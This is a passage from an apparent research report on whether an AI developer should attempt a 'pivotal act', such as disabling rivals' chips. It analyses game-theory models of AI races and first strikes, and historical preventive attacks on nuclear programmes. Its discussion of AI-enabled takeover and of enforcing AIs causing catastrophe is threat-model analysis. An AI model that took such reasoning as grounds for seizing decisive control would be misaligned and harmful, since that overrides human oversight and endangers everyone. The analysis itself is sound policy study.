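In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 4% among superforecasters and 8% among experts on nuclear risk. For extinction by nuclear weapons, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the medians were 0.074% and 0.55%. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests, very roughly, that 2% of such catastrophes would lead to extinction on the superforecasters' figures and 7% on the experts'. Only 13 nuclear experts answered these questions.

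Forecasters reasoned that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live on isolated islands or in the Arctic, which would not be targets. They disagreed most about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. Some thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could bring on a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would cause one.

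If a pivotal act had a 50% chance of starting a nuclear war on this scale, the chance of extinction would be about 1% on the superforecasters' figures and 3.4% on the experts'. The 5% used in the model is therefore high if *c* covers only extinction by nuclear weapons. It is easier to defend if *c* also includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, a lasting tyranny imposed by the victors, or a war fought with new AI-designed weapons. The forecasters were also not considering a government that had just lost its data centres to an unknown attacker and feared losing its missiles next.

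With the example's numbers, whether the company can trust its own AI system matters more than whether it starts a war. If *c* is zero for both options and *a* is 50%, total risk is about 45% with the act and 42.5% with the slower route. The act is still worse because the enforcing AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If *m* were zero instead and *c* stayed at its original values, total risk with the act would fall to about 42%, slightly below the slower route's 43%.

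But the model gives no weight to a war that humanity survives. A war that killed a tenth of the world's population would kill more than 800 million people, and a person could reasonably reject the act for that reason even if it reduced existential risk. Such a war would also affect the later risk from AI. It might destroy chip factories and lengthen the delay, or leave hostile governments that rebuilt their AI projects in secret and spent less on making them safe.

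## Game-theory models of racing and first strikes

Whether a plan for a pivotal act makes rivals race depends on what they think they would gain by racing. Game theory deals with choices like this, in which each side's best option depends on what the other side does. A modeller lists the players, their options and each player's payoff from every combination of options. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. A game can have several equilibria. The numbers below, like those in the earlier calculation, are invented, so the games are not evidence of which motives companies and governments have.

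### How a plan for control can start a race

Critch expects that if a developer intends to carry out a pivotal act, its competitors will race, and a simple game shows when that would happen. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race to build advanced AI or abstain. Any attempt to build it has a probability *p* of ending in a catastrophe, which gives both developers a payoff of −1. If the AI is safe, the developer that was first gets *u*₁ and its rival gets a smaller payoff, *u*₂. If both abstain, both get 0.

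The result depends on what the first developer to succeed does next. If it immediately takes control of all other AI development, its rival never finishes, and the world runs the risk *p* only once, even if both were racing. Otherwise, the rival finishes too, and both attempts have to go well.

Suppose *u*₁ is 1, *u*₂ is 0.5 and *p* is 60%. A developer's expected payoff is then:

| Developer's choice | Rival abstains | Rival races; first success takes control | Rival races; both attempts go ahead |
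|---|---|---|---|
| Race | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.72 |
| Abstain | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

When two developers race for control, each is equally likely to be first, so a safe outcome is worth 0.75 to each on average. The expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6, or −0.3. A developer that abstains while its rival races gets 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6, or −0.4, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe but gives up its chance of being first. If both attempts go ahead, the chance that both succeed is only 16%, so joining the race lowers the payoff from −0.4 to −0.72.

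Without control, each developer does better by abstaining whatever its rival does, so nobody races. With control, it is still an equilibrium for both to abstain, but so is both racing. A credible plan for control can therefore create a race between developers that would otherwise both have abstained.

The plan would have to be credible to set off a race. With these numbers, a developer whose rival is racing will race too only if it thinks there is at least a 76% chance that the first success would end the race. Even a developer certain of this will race only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to race. Idle talk about burning GPUs would not be enough, but a working tool for doing so might be.

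The same plan can also make the world safer. If *p* is only 10%, both developers race whether or not the first to succeed takes control, because the prize is worth the risk. The chance of catastrophe is 19% without control, because the world runs the risk twice, and 10% with it. If *p* is 30%, both race when the first to succeed takes control and only one races otherwise, but the chance of catastrophe is 30% either way. The plan can start a race where neither developer would otherwise build AI only if *p* is above 50%.

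Supporters of pivotal acts believe AI is very dangerous, and if their rivals agreed, announcing such a plan would be a mistake. But Yudkowsky's careless developer thinks the danger is small and would race anyway. The game also treats taking control as harmless and holds *p* fixed, although developers in a race would probably spend less time on safety. In the 10% case, haste would have to nearly double the danger of each attempt to cancel the benefit of control.

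### The trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. People who call an AI race inevitable often have this game in mind. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would instead be a trust dilemma, in which a state does best by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back, and races only if it expects the rival to race. The small game with control is a trust dilemma when *p* is 60% and a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is 45%.

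In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing even if it is sure its rival will hold back.

This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections do not have to be perfect, only good enough to keep each state's confidence above a critical level. That level falls as mutual restraint becomes more attractive compared with a race, but it is sensitive to the payoffs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* uses the same game, under its older name, the stag hunt, with a payoff of 3 for mutual restraint and the other payoffs unchanged. With those payoffs, a state needs to be 50% confident.

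Katzke and Futerman argue that restraint is highly valuable, using two premises from people who want to race. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The other is that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. On these premises, a nuclear power about to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

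Winning the race might be little better than losing it, because the leader would be in danger even if nobody attacked it. An AI system able to defeat the armies of great powers could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman think that such a large advantage would probably require AI to improve very suddenly, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the makers did keep control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of their country.

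Their case is weaker for a government that discounts these dangers. In one of their examples, American leaders believe that they have a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence, and that China is 20% likely to build it if the United States does not. If they regard Chinese domination as no better than extinction, they will accept the 10% risk of losing control and build it. An agreement would change their minds only if it brought the chance of China building it below 10%. A government that was almost certain of controlling its AI would want still more assurance that its rival would hold back, and might prefer to race even if it were sure of that.

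A plan for surprise enforcement makes the trust dilemma harder to solve. Other states would learn from it that somebody expects a decisive advantage and means to use it. Inspections could not easily reassure them, because inspectors can count data centres but cannot check what a developer would do with its lead.

### The Suicide Region

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* distinguishes the decision to build nuclear weapons from the decision to use them. If each side can retaliate after an attack and neither can safely strike first, the decision to use them is a stag hunt, in which each side holds its fire as long as it expects the other to do so. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of an AI catastrophe does not restrain states from deploying AGI in the way that fear of nuclear war restrains them from using nuclear weapons.

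In his model, two states compete to deploy an AGI worth *V*. Deploying it costs *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state *D*. More time for safety research raises *π*, though each extra year helps less than the one before. The state that comes second receives a share *S* of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are:

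Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same on both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead once *V* is above this threshold, which does not contain *D*:

*I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*π*]

If the state asked only whether deployment was worth its risks, it would use a threshold that rises with *D*:

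[*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)*π*]

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A state in this region expects to lose by deploying AGI, but deploys it anyway because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. A worse disaster widens the region.

For a nuclear first strike, let *V* be the gain from a successful strike and *π* the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. A state that waits stays at peace and gets 0, so it strikes only if *V* is above:

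[*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*

Suppose *S* is zero, *π* is 50% and *I* is 10. If a disaster means a loss of 100, a state will launch a nuclear first strike only if it stands to gain more than 120, but it will deploy an AGI worth just over 20. If a disaster means a loss of 1,000, the nuclear threshold rises to 1,020 and the AGI threshold stays at 20. When the disaster loss is 100, a state whose AGI is worth 50 expects to lose 35 by deploying it and 50 by letting its rival deploy first.

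When *S* is zero, the nuclear threshold is the same as the threshold for a state that asks only whether deploying AGI is worth the risk. The contrast between the two cases therefore comes entirely from what happens to a state that waits. In the nuclear case nobody attacks it, while in the AGI case its rival deploys an equally dangerous system. If the state could expect its rival to wait too, the prospect of a worse disaster would deter both from deploying.

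Tan says he is modelling a race already under way, in which each state assumes the other is accelerating. States in his model also cannot stop a rival by force, whereas they could under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the regime of deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose. So the model does not show that deterrence would fail, although the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* uses the same reasoning to conclude that it would.

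The nuclear formula also shows how superhuman tools could make a first strike tempting. Suppose *I* stays at 10 and a disaster has a payoff of −1,000. If a first strike has a 10% chance of destroying the enemy's weapons, a state needs to gain more than 9,100 from success to make it worthwhile. If an AI system that can find hidden missiles raises the chance to 90%, the threshold drops to about 122. A government that feared for its missiles after losing its data centres could no longer assume that waiting meant peace, so the threat of a terrible war would deter it less.

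Tan also considers a state that thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. If *S* is zero, its threshold for deployment becomes:

[*I* − *D*(*π*<sub>self</sub> − *π*<sub>rival</sub>)] / *π*<sub>self</sub>

If a disaster is again a loss of 100, and the state thinks its own AGI is 50% likely to be safe and its rival's 40%, the threshold falls from 20 to zero. The state would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it, just to keep its rival from deploying one. A greater fear of disaster would make it more eager to deploy first.

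Supporters of pivotal acts reason similarly about a careful developer with a careless rival close behind. Going first reduces the danger if the developer is right that it is safer and that its rival would otherwise deploy. But both rivals can believe they are the more careful one, and at most one of them is right.

Tan's proposed remedies change the payoffs. A regulator could make states deposit money that they would lose if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice each state's loss from the disaster to make states as cautious as a planner who cared about both countries. Tan admits nobody could pay that much, though he thinks smaller deposits would help. Sharing the prize would have the same effect if, with the numbers above, the state that came second received about 45% of it. Tan thinks a limited AI disaster would slow the race only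 if it led governments to adopt measures like these.

A developer planning a pivotal act could use the second remedy and commit in advance to sharing what its AI produces. Its rivals would have to be able to enforce that commitment, however, and they might not be able to if the developer were strong enough to disable all their chips.

### RAND's models of acceleration and sabotage

Tan asks what a state should do when its rival is sure to deploy. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model an earlier decision in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. The model assumes that exactly one of them is certain to build AGI, so neither can prevent it.

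The country that builds AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both also lose *c* because of the added danger. When only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than half. Accelerating alone therefore adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to a country's expected payoff, before subtracting *c*. If this gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma. Both can then stay at the baseline pace if each trusts the other to do so.

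Let *A* be 100, *B* 20 and *x* 20%, so that the gain from accelerating alone is 24. If both countries put *c*, the harm from the added danger, at 10, each accelerates whatever the other does. If they put it at 30, neither wants to accelerate alone, so the fear of catastrophe can keep a race from starting in RAND's model. But once one country has accelerated, the other does better by accelerating too, however large *c* is, because it suffers *c* in any case. Tan found the same cancellation.

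A plan for a pivotal act would probably increase the gap between *A* and *B*. Suppose the countries put *c* at 27, so they can cooperate. If they now expect the winner to disable the loser's AI, the loser gets nothing from AGI, and *B* falls from 20 to zero. The gain from accelerating alone rises to 30, which is more than *c*. Both countries therefore accelerate, even though no one has carried out the act and AI is no more dangerous than before.

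Countries face this decision repeatedly, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each round brings returns from ordinary progress in AI. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, these returns matter more than the final prize, and a country that gains more from careful development can be patient. A country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if its rival ever accelerates.

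When *c* is 10, countries that choose only once both accelerate. If they choose repeatedly and ordinary progress brings the same returns at either pace, the threat of permanent acceleration is enough to maintain cooperation as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 42%. Above that, a country gains by cheating, because it may well win before its rival can respond. Retaliation also requires each country to notice when the other accelerates. Secret projects are therefore especially damaging to this kind of cooperation, as are tools that could end the race in one day, which would leave no time to retaliate.

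Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, adds sabotage to the choices. His models also have the United States and China as the two players. He begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which the players damage each other's projects as well as speeding up their own. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country is better off choosing sabotage regardless of what its rival does, so both choose it.

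Root then adds repeated rounds, the option of striking first, and destabilising "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each makes competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes accumulating dangers that both countries share, such as AI misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of dangerous AI to others. The countries may then have reason to cooperate on preventing that spread.

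Repetition helps cooperation in one RAND model and hurts it in the other because its effect depends on what a country can do between rounds. Future rounds are a reason for restraint if each country can respond to the other's cheating in time, but a reason to strike sooner if an early success could leave a rival unable to respond. A pivotal act is meant to leave rivals unable to respond, so a plan for one is more likely to create the second situation.

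### What changes when the assumptions are relaxed

The pressure to race in these models comes mostly from the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. In the small game, raising *u*₂ from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the benefit of joining a race for control from 0.1 to 0.02, so a modest drawback to racing would be enough to keep a developer out. The loser might do fairly well if it could copy the winner's methods, or if AI improved gradually enough for several countries to keep up. Abraham and colleagues point out that coming second might even be better, in which case their model would give different results.

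*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), describes a race in which each state can deploy a powerful but risky version of a technology, deploy a weaker and safer one, or wait and learn more. The more hostile the states are, the more each minds losing to the other. The researchers find that greater hostility never makes a disaster less likely. A country that is far behind tends to give up. One that is close enough to win, but only by cutting corners on safety, may take the risk if it is hostile enough to the leader. In that case, the danger falls if the lagging country catches up.

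Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the overall danger, because a state that had been avoiding a risky version of the technology may decide to use it when it becomes somewhat safer. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the danger.

A company planning a pivotal act would therefore want a lead so large that its rivals gave up. A one-year lead, as in the report's opening example, could be the worst size if rivals thought they could close it by taking risks. Rivals would also have more reason to be hostile to a company that planned to disable their chips than to one that planned only to sell a better product.

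The models also assume that everyone knows how dangerous AI is and agrees about it. When developers disagree, a single optimist can change the outcome. Suppose one developer in the small game puts *p* at 30% and the other puts it at 60%. The optimist races whether or not the first success brings control. The pessimist joins only if it does, to avoid coming second. Governments trying to prevent a race would have to persuade the most optimistic developer of the danger, and then assure the others that it had been persuaded.

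Uncertainty about who is ahead could matter as much as disagreement about the danger. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI. In that period, a government might strike at a project that was years from success, or ignore one that was nearly finished. Better information would prevent both mistakes, but it could also cause a crisis. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while AGI is far off, then to provoke a last-minute sprint when a country sees that its rival is about to win.

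These models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct the companies, but in most discussions of pivotal acts the developer is a company that might act without telling its government. Adding more players does not remove the cancellation in Tan's model, since a disaster would still hurt all of them equally, but it does make trust harder. If a developer has one rival that is 90% likely to hold back, there is a 10% chance that the rival races. With ten such rivals deciding independently, the chance that at least one races is about 65%.

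Divisions inside a country could make racing or a surprise attack more or less likely. Leaders who expected superintelligence to give them power at home might want to race even if their country as a whole would be worse off. But officials, engineers and soldiers who disagreed with them could refuse to take part or warn the other side, and a surprise attack would need at least some of them to cooperate.

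## The historical record of the atomic monopoly and preventive strikes

In the summer of 1945, the United States was in roughly the position of the company in the chip example. It alone had a powerful new weapon, its leaders expected a hostile rival to build the same weapon in the coming years, and a few Americans wanted to use the lead to prevent that. The government decided against it. Since then, several governments have attacked the nuclear programmes of weaker countries. These cases are the closest thing to direct evidence of whether force can stop a dangerous technology and how it affects trust between states.

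### The American atomic monopoly

The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons from its first test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Soon after the war, General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb programme, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would allow only firm allies to make atomic weapons and would destroy the plants of any other country that tried. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Some members of the American elite wanted preventive strikes on the Soviet Union even after the monopoly ended, during the 1950s, as the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

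President Truman rejected preventive war on moral grounds, and in 1950 called it a weapon of dictators. There were also practical objections. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949, a committee of senior officers estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to keep Soviet troops out of Western Europe. American intelligence also knew little about where the Soviet bomb plants were or how quickly they were progressing. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month.

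The atomic bomb was therefore a weak tool in the sense discussed earlier. It could have killed millions of people without reliably stopping the Soviet programme, and it could not have protected America's allies from the war that would have followed. Yudkowsky has in mind a tool that finds and disables the dangerous equipment itself, and America's refusal to launch a preventive strike is poor evidence of what a government would do with such a tool.

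The United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of warheads and never fought a nuclear war. That outcome gives some support to the American decision against a preventive strike, but the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 might have ended differently, and nobody can tell from a single case how much of the outcome was luck.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States also tried negotiation. In March 1946, a committee led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. Any dangerous plant in national hands would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to work out what a country's engineers intended to do with it.

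The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He kept the authority and its inspectors but added swift penalties for violations, which no member of the Security Council would be able to veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and the veto would stay. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union later blocked it in the Security Council. In 1947 the Soviet government offered periodic inspections of declared plants, but Western governments thought this too weak because a state could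 build a plant without declaring it.

The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. America's allies had a majority at the United Nations, so without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose any vote on penalties. Foreign inspectors would have seen Soviet mines and factories, and perhaps military weaknesses. The Soviet Union would also have had to give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. Two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

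Acheson thought Baruch's attack on the veto would doom the plan for little benefit, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the treaty said. But a more generous offer might have failed too. Stalin had put the Soviet bomb programme on an emergency footing two weeks after Hiroshima, and spies had already given his scientists the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, which they closely copied.

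The monopoly gave the Soviet Union a reason to hurry even though the American government had no plan to destroy Soviet plants. Critch's point about the harm done by intending to attack may therefore also apply to having the means. A company that asked for negotiations while keeping a chip-destroying tool in reserve would face the same difficulty as Baruch, because its rivals would have to open their data centres to inspectors before it gave up the tool.

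### Israel's raid on Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly complete research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The reactor was under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, the inspections and accounting used to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Many officials abroad condemned the raid as an attack on that system too.

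On one reading, the raid worked. Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, thanked the Israelis after the 1991 Gulf War for making his country's task easier. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later led Israeli military intelligence, wrote that Iraq and Syria never fully resumed their programmes after Israel bombed them. Iraq also lost an important supplier when France refused to help its programme after the raid (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*).

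The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls Yadlin's claim misleading at best. It cites the scholars Hegghammer, Reiter and Betts, who found that the raid convinced Iraq's leaders they needed a nuclear deterrent. An analysis published by Harvard's Belfer Center likewise concludes that Iraq pursued nuclear weapons with far more focus and determination after the attack, and was close to being able to build them when the Gulf War interrupted the work.

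The best-known figures come from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected. He told CNN in 2003 that when Israel bombed the reactor, Iraq had 400 scientists and technicians and had invested $400 million in the programme. Afterwards, he said, the programme grew to 7,000 people and $10 billion, and switched from plutonium to secretly enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the type that sustains a nuclear explosion. Israel had feared that the reactor would make roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. Hamza said it would have made less, while the secret programme was designed to make enough material for six bombs a year.

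The same figures can support the view that the raid succeeded, since Iraq lost its $400 million investment and ten years and $10 billion later still had no bomb. Hamza is also an imperfect witness. Former colleagues disputed his account of his own importance, and he made claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion that turned out to be false. Even if his numbers are right, they do not show how much of the growth the raid caused. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s and might have expanded the programme anyway.

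The evidence is clearer that Iraq's nuclear programme became harder to attack. In 1991, the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites for weeks with far more aircraft than Israel had used. According to Fuhrmann, many bombs missed, and some facilities survived partly because the Americans did not know where they were or that they existed. The bombing alone did not end the programme, and after Iraq's defeat international inspectors found and dismantled most of what was left.

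Syria reacted differently. In 2007, Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that North Korea was helping Syria build. Bush declined, and later wrote that the mission would have been easy but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel then bombed the reactor itself. Few leaders complained, there was no war, and Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Israel did not admit to the raid for more than ten years, which probably made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. So a surprise attack does not always cause the breakdown of trust that mesaoptimizer expects, at least when the target is weak, has few allies and has something to hide.

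### Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

Iran learned from Osirak and spread its programme over many sites, some of them underground. Iraq had bombed the unfinished power station at Bushehr several times in the 1980s, but the best-known attack before 2025 was a covert one using Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at the Natanz plant until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted making it.

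Outside experts estimated that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The worm's designers also lost control of where it went, and it spread to tens of thousands of computers in other countries. It did little damage there because they had programmed it to act only on equipment like that at Natanz. After researchers published its workings, Iran knew what to look for and other states could study the technique.

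A 2015 agreement reduced Iran's stock of enriched uranium more than Stuxnet had. Iran shipped nearly all of it abroad and accepted a limit of 3.67% enrichment, far below the roughly 90% that a bomb usually requires. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits. In April 2021, two days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%.

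Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites openly from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The Israeli military called its operation "preemptive", but The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* observes that Prime Minister Netanyahu seemed to justify it as preventive self-defence against a more distant danger. A second and longer war began on 28 February 2026. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but the two sides were still exchanging fire in November.

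The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left no identifiable way for those plants to produce weapons-grade uranium (Iran International, 2025, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*). The institute judged in May 2026 that the second war had also set back Iran's ability to turn uranium into a weapon. Vilches Arguello (2026) reports in *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* that the strikes also killed people central to that work.

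Nobody outside Iran can say where its enriched uranium is. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* summarises the IAEA's confidential report of 13 November 2026. The agency could not verify the location or condition of 8,599.6 kg of uranium enriched to lower levels, or of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, which would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. It also could not conclude that Iran had kept the material out of weapons. The agency's inability to verify this is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb, as the Iranian news site Tabnak stresses in *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026).

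There is also an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 and the IAEA planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing started that morning. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost every day. It withdrew its inspectors at the end of that month for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, and by November the IAEA (2025) had inspected many of the sites that the attacks had not hit. But Britain, France and Germany had triggered the return of UN sanctions, and on 20 November Iran declared the Cairo agreement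 over. A year later, after the second war, inspectors were visiting only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

Some of this predated the strikes. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) notes that the agency admitted in May 2025 that it could no longer continuously track the state of Iran's programme. But the strikes made the situation much worse and gave Iran a reason to treat inspections as a threat. Military action has twice followed critical findings by the IAEA, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their attacks. Chatham House argues that with inspectors shut out, governments have to rely on their own intelligence and have no agreed facts from which to start negotiating.

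The United States, Britain, France and Germany insist that Iran first let the inspectors back in. In a joint statement reported in Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* (2026), Iran, China and Russia say that the attacks and threats must end before inspections can fully resume, and that Iran needs credible assurances that they will not start again. It is hard to see who could give such an assurance after two wars in nine months.

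The fighting also spread. The IAEA (2026) told its board that a drone strike in May 2026 damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, which had to use backup diesel generators. In November, Bahrain was intercepting Iranian aerial attacks and Kuwait was defending itself against hostile drones, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Iran, Israel and the United States had other quarrels, so not all of this conflict followed from the attacks on nuclear sites. Still, although the first round of strikes destroyed nearly all its targets, the same governments went to war over the programme again eight months later.

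### Statistical studies of attacks on nuclear programmes

Three cases can illustrate almost any theory, so Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, another political scientist, collected all the cases they could find. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009), they examined when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons between 1941 and 2000. They used statistics to test which features of each pair of countries made this more likely.

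Earlier violence between the two countries was the clearest predictor of an attack. In the published version, its estimated effect is almost three times the margin of statistical error, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. According to the entry for Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) in an online atlas of replications, a separate team later obtained the same result from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases. States were also more likely to target highly authoritarian countries and countries whose foreign policy differed sharply from their own. Contrary to what many scholars had assumed, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back; states that felt sufficiently threatened accepted those risks.

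This weakens the hope that the likely consequences would deter a government from a pivotal act. But Fuhrmann also describes individual decisions in which the consequences clearly mattered. President Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear plants, possibly with tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs, but American officials judged the military consequences too severe, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In the 1980s, Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute, partly for fear of condemnation. Fuhrmann thinks the strike could well have led to war. In 1994, the United States was prepared to risk a war over North Korea's programme before the two countries reached an agreement, which later collapsed.

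Fuhrmann and Kreps also studied whether attacks work by comparing peacetime and wartime cases among 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. Even when the Allies knew exactly where to strike, they often had to attack again. They attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway several times during the Second World War, and one large bombing raid in 1943 set back production by only a few months.

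The attacks that did delay a nuclear program came long before the target could build a bomb, when international law gives an attacker the least justification. A developer planning a pivotal act would face a similar problem. Its rivals would be easiest to stop while they were years from building anything dangerous, but that is also when it would be hardest to convince others that stopping them was necessary.

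In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their findings to Iran. They thought an attack was less likely than the news coverage suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with Iran. The attack came 13 years later, after Israel and Iran had fired directly at each other in 2024. That sequence fits their theory that open conflict makes an attack more likely, though the attack itself fits their forecast less well. They also doubted that an attack would work, since Iran had many sites, might be hiding others and could rebuild without foreign help. The strikes did far more damage to the known plants than their doubts implied. Their warning about hidden sites has held up better, given how little anyone knows about the plant at Isfahan.

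### How far these cases apply to AI

There are few cases, and the number depends on what counts as an attack. A later study described in Lawfare lists 70 since 1942 because it also includes covert operations such as assassinations, which were the most common method. Many operations have probably stayed secret, and successful sabotage is the least likely to become known.

Attackers also choose their targets, which can bias the record in either direction. Israel bombed Osirak and the Syrian reactor partly because each programme depended on one site, so the modest delays that followed may overstate what an attack on an average programme would achieve. But states also tend to attack the countries they think most determined to build a bomb, and some of those would have continued regardless, so the record may instead understate the effect. Nobody can observe what Iraq would have done if Israel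 had not bombed Osirak.

Germany was a great power when the Allies attacked its nuclear programme, but they were already at war with it. Iraq, Iran and Syria were all far weaker than a great power. States have considered attacking nuclear-armed rivals, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969, but have mostly not done so. The abstract of *Replication Data for: Unfair fights* describes a model of war in which a rising state is more likely to face a preventive attack when it is much weaker than its rival than when the two are close in strength. By that reasoning, rough equality between the United States and China offers some protection against preventive attacks on AI projects. A developer with superhuman tools could remove that protection by making every other state weak by comparison.

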